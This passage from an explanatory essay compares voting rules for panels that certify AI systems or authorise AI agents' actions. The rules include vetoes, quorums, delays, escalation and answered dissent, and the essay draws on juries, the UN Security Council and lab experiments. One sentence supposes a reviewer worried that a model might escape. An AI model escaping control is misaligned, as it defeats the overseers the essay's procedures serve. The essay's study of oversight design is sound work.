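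The result also depends on members using the third option, voting against without a veto. If everyone expects the others only to approve or veto, one vote against changes nothing, and the group behaves as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues consider this outcome unstable. They also show that for any given quality of evidence, some quorum k gives the best possible result, but that no single quorum is best for every quality of evidence. A panel that judges both training runs and public releases might therefore need two quorums.

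### Testing the third vote

In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe tested these predictions with 864 participants at the University of Bonn. Groups of nine did the two-jar task from Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's jury experiment, and each member's ball again pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. Over the last 25 of 50 rounds, groups made mistakes 38.3% of the time under unanimity, 12.7% under majority voting with a veto and 12.3% under plain majority voting. Nearly all the improvement over unanimity came from fewer false refusals.

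In another version, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue, so a red ball almost proved that the computer had picked the red jar. Plain majority voting led to mistakes 29.3% of the time, against 13.3% with a veto and 10.0% under unanimity. The difference between the veto and unanimity was not statistically significant. A voter with a red ball is like the biological weapons specialist who sees a danger that her colleagues cannot, which is why a panel might want to keep a veto even if it seldom needs one.

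The wording of the ballot made a large difference. In the successful version, participants chose between "blue", "red" and "veto". Other groups had the same three options labelled "blue", "abstain" and "red", with "red" as the veto. Their error rate rose to 36.3%, almost as high as under unanimity. Among participants who saw a red ball, 28% vetoed, compared with 2% in the successful version. Bouton and colleagues doubt that relabelling would affect experienced voters such as diplomats. Still, if the third option on a certification ballot were a veto, "approve", "doubt" and "block" would be clearer labels than "approve", "abstain" and "object".

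Given these results, the choice between "all must agree" and "anyone may block" matters less than letting people vote against certification without blocking it. "Anyone may block" is easier to fix, because it needs only that extra option and a quorum of approvals. But a holdout with a private motive still has as much power to block as before.

The United Nations Security Council moved in this direction. Its charter requires nine votes of fifteen, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. Read literally, that makes a permanent member's abstention a veto. Bouton and colleagues describe how the members stopped reading it that way. In 1947 Britain abstained on a resolution and asked the others not to treat this as a veto. Between 1946 and 1997 the council passed 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without the explicit support of all five permanent members, and in 1973 it passed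 one without the support of any of them.

### Tolerating an objection

Criminal juries in England and Wales must first try to agree unanimously. If they haven't agreed after at least two hours, the judge may accept a verdict supported by ten of the twelve. A certification panel could copy this by seeking unanimity for a week and then accepting six approvals out of seven. But the overruled reviewer may be the only one who understands the danger. Members who know the threshold will drop may also stop listening to her before it does.

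Bouton and colleagues suggest a variant that separates serious objections from ordinary doubts. A proposal would pass if a majority voted for it and no more than a set number of members cast the strongest vote against it. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this would let members share information as well as their main rule does.

A panel could also let each member keep a veto except those with a conflict of interest. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which normally decided by consensus, agreed in 1992 that it could act without the consent of a state that had grossly violated its commitments. It used this "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia that July. An AI panel could similarly ignore an objection from a reviewer who owned shares in a competitor. This rule would not help against a holdout whose motive nobody could prove.

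### Vetoes that delay

Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them alone, as it did with the 2004 ban on hunting foxes with dogs. A delay forces the majority to vote again and gives opponents time to find evidence or public support, but a determined majority can still pass the bill by waiting.

For a safety panel, the benefit of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose any one of seven reviewers can postpone a system for three months, after which five approvals are enough. If a new test during those months catches half of the unsafe systems that would otherwise pass, false approvals fall from 2.9% to about 1.5%. About half of all safe systems wait three months, and the panel still refuses 2.6% of all safe systems. If nobody runs a new test, the false-approval rate stays at 2.9%, and the safe systems are delayed with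 no gain in safety.

The length of the delay matters too. Companies replace their leading models within months, so a year's delay could block a release as effectively as an absolute veto. If the delay is shorter than the reviewer's test, the release could go ahead before the test is finished.

### Vetoes that others can override

The best-known overridable veto belongs to the US president, whom Congress can overrule by a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes that presidents returned with their objections. Overrides are rare when the threshold is high and become easier as it falls, until a veto does little more than force another vote.

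A separate panel can also decide whether to override a veto. US federal agencies may not go ahead with projects that would jeopardise an endangered species, but since 1978 a committee made up mostly of cabinet members and agency heads has been able to grant exemptions if five members vote for them. In 1979 it unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish. Congress exempted the dam by law later that year, which shows that a veto also depends on who can change the rule that created it.

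In the seven-reviewer example, suppose that any objection sends a system to a second panel of seven, which can certify it with six approvals. If the two panels' errors are independent, this scheme certifies 0.4% of unsafe systems, the same as a single panel requiring six approvals, but refuses 8% of safe ones instead of 15%. It requires a second review for about half of the safe systems and almost all of the unsafe ones.

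The improvement would be smaller if both panels read the same test reports. Whoever appoints the panels also gains influence, since a developer that couldn't choose the first panel could still get its system certified by choosing the second.

### Vetoes limited to one field

A specialist can hold a veto that covers only the matters she understands. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to dump dredged or fill material in rivers and wetlands, but the Environmental Protection Agency can forbid a disposal site if it would do unacceptable harm to water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation. The expense of a project is not grounds for a veto. In January 2023 the agency used this power against a proposed mine in Alaska, the 14th time it had done so in about fifty years.

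This limit stops the four software engineers from each blocking a biology answer that they don't understand. But the panel then relies on only a few people to catch the dangers in each field. If a single specialist misses 30% of the dangers that only she could recognise, the panel certifies 30% of the systems with those dangers. Two specialists with independent errors and a veto each would cut this to 9%, but raise false refusals from 10% to 19%.

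Some dangers also fall between fields. A biologist might judge that a model gives no dangerous advice, and a security specialist might judge that nobody could steal it, without either considering what the model would do if it ran laboratory equipment unsupervised. Someone must decide whether an objection lies within the objector's field, and a company that wanted to defeat a veto could define that field narrowly.

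### Dissent that must be answered

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires managers to answer a dissent but gives the dissenter no power to block a decision. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to endorse it and file written reasons, which managers must address before they proceed. An employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose names for one of its seats. A senior official then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. The agency publishes a summary, and the employee can ask it to release the full file.

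Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, the commission rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running throughout.

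These rules give a dissenter almost no power as a holdout, so an agency can let any employee use them. Publication also lets outsiders judge the answer. But the officials who answer may be defending their own decision, and an answer can satisfy the procedure without resolving the danger. If a reviewer had been right about an AI system that nobody could withdraw, her published dissent would help assign blame but would not undo the release.

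### A formula with vetoes, a quorum and escalation

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, combine several of these devices in one formula. Theirs is a system for authorising what AI agents do, such as shutting down a cloud server, rather than for certifying the AI itself. Independent evaluators examine each proposed action and vote to approve, reject or abstain. Some of them may hold vetoes. With an approval quorum k and a rejection limit r, the outcome is:

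- reject, if any veto holder rejects or at least r evaluators reject;
- approve, if neither of those is true and at least k evaluators approve;
- escalate, in every other case.

One prototype has seven evaluators of five types, one of which brings in a human. Low-risk actions need three approvals from at least two types, and high-risk actions need four from at least three. For protected resources, the human and the two evaluators that check what else depends on the resource can also veto an action. Requiring several types of evaluator is meant to stop one kind of mistake from deciding the outcome. But the evaluators all examine the same file, so an error in it could mislead them all.

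The formula would work the same way for a certification panel. Suppose a panel of seven reviewers needs six approvals to certify a system and refuses it if three reviewers object, and only the biology and security specialists hold vetoes. Five reviewers approve, a software engineer objects and another reviewer abstains. The panel does not refuse the system, because the only objector has no veto, but it is one approval short of certifying it, so the case goes to a higher authority. The panel would have certified the system despite the engineer's objection if the abstainer had approved, and would have refused it if the objector had been the security specialist.

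Much then depends on who decides the escalated cases. In the seven-reviewer example, leaving vetoes aside, five approvals and two objections occur for 12% of safe systems and 2.5% of unsafe ones. The rule becomes 5-of-7 if the official deciding these cases approves them all, and 6-of-7 if the official refuses them all. A developer's chief executive in that role would decide how strict the rule is in close cases.

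Under the formula, a veto holder who abstains does not block approval. He and Yu reduce this danger by escalating whenever a required type of evaluator is missing, and they record every vote and objection as well as the result. They tested the system on 10,000 simulated requests to check that the software enforced its rules, but this test cannot show whether the evaluators' judgements were sound. They acknowledge that an approved action is not necessarily the best one.

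Few experiments compare rules of this kind. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a small trial in which six AI evaluators judged six technical designs under four rules, ranging from a unanimous hard veto to a weighted average of scores. A rule that AI agents had designed accepted two of the six, and a revised version accepted three. The trial counted how many designs each rule accepted but did not assess their quality, so it cannot show that the revision was an improvement.

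### Searching for a deployment that everyone accepts

Another way to soften unanimity is to change what people vote on. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider a developer that can combine several options, for example by sending 90% of users' requests to a powerful model and 10% to a more robust one. They assume each stakeholder scores every option and accepts a mix if its average score reaches a personal minimum. Stakeholders keep their scores and minimums private and answer only yes or no to each proposed mix.

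In one example, someone rejects each of the three options on its own, but everyone accepts a mix of the three at 25%, 60% and 15%.

| Stakeholder | Score for option 1 | Score for option 2 | Score for option 3 | Minimum | Score for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No such mix need exist. If one stakeholder insists that option 1 make up at least 60% and another insists on 60% for option 2, nothing satisfies both. Choo and colleagues' basic method finds an acceptable mix or proves that there is none:

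1. Propose a mix and ask the stakeholders whether they accept it. Stop if they all do.
2. If one rejects it, find that person's exact limits by testing mixes of an option they accept and an option they reject, narrowing the range each time.
3. Calculate a mix that satisfies all the limits found so far, and return to step 1. If there is none, no mix can satisfy everyone.

With n stakeholders, m options and scores measured in steps of ε, the method needs at most on the order of n² + nm·log(1/ε) questions. For seven stakeholders, three options and steps of 0.01, that is about 190, ignoring constant factors. Choo and colleagues also prove that any method that is always right needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to n and with log(1/ε), which is on the order of 17 in the same example. A randomised version needs fewer questions on average when stakeholders greatly outnumber options,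 because it works out the limits of only a small share of stakeholders. Starting with the people most likely to object can also save questions.

A person might tolerate 17 questions about a deployment, but probably not 190 if each one required a new safety review. The method also assumes that people answer honestly and consistently. If a holdout rejected every option, the search would end after three questions and correctly conclude from those answers that no acceptable mix exists. Settling for the mix that the most stakeholders accept doesn't make the search easy, because finding it is computationally hard in general, even when everyone's scores are known. But with only seven reviewers, a computer could check every possible group of supporters.

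Averaging is the weakest part of the method when dangers are severe. A reviewer who thinks that one model might escape will not be reassured if it handles only a quarter of the requests, because one escape is enough to cause the harm. The method can represent her as rejecting any mix that includes that model, but then mixing gains nothing. Finding that no mix is acceptable is still useful, because the developer then knows to add a safeguard or a new option instead of bargaining further over the old ones.

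### How the rules compare

The percentages below come from the seven-reviewer example and assume independent errors and reviewers who vote as they judge.

| Rule | False approval | False refusal | Holdouts | Chosen panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or individual veto | 0.02% | 52% | One can block | Screening out objectors pays most |
| Five approvals and no veto | At most 2.9%, less if reviewers veto on strong evidence | At least 2.6%, more if they veto carelessly | One can block | Appointer need only avoid likely vetoers and find five approvers |
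| Six of seven | 0.4% | 15% | Takes two to block | Screening pays less |
| One objection delays, then five of seven | 1.5% with a good new test, 2.9% without | 2.6%, and about half of safe systems wait | One can delay | Screening can remove the delay |
| One objection leads to a second panel, which needs six of seven | 0.4% | 8% | One can force a second review | Appointer of the second panel has great influence |
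| One specialist's veto within her field | 30% of the dangers only she could see | 10% | Only she can block | One lenient specialist is enough |
| Dissent that must be answered | Depends on the official who decides | Depends on the official who decides | Nobody can block | Dissent from outside the panel can expose a biased choice |
| Quorum of six, refusal at three objections, escalation between | 0.4% to 2.9% before any vetoes | 2.6% to 15% before any vetoes | Only veto holders can block alone | Choice of veto holders and of the escalation official matters most |
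| Simple majority | 12.6% | 0.3% | Takes four to block | Screening pays little unless most experts object |
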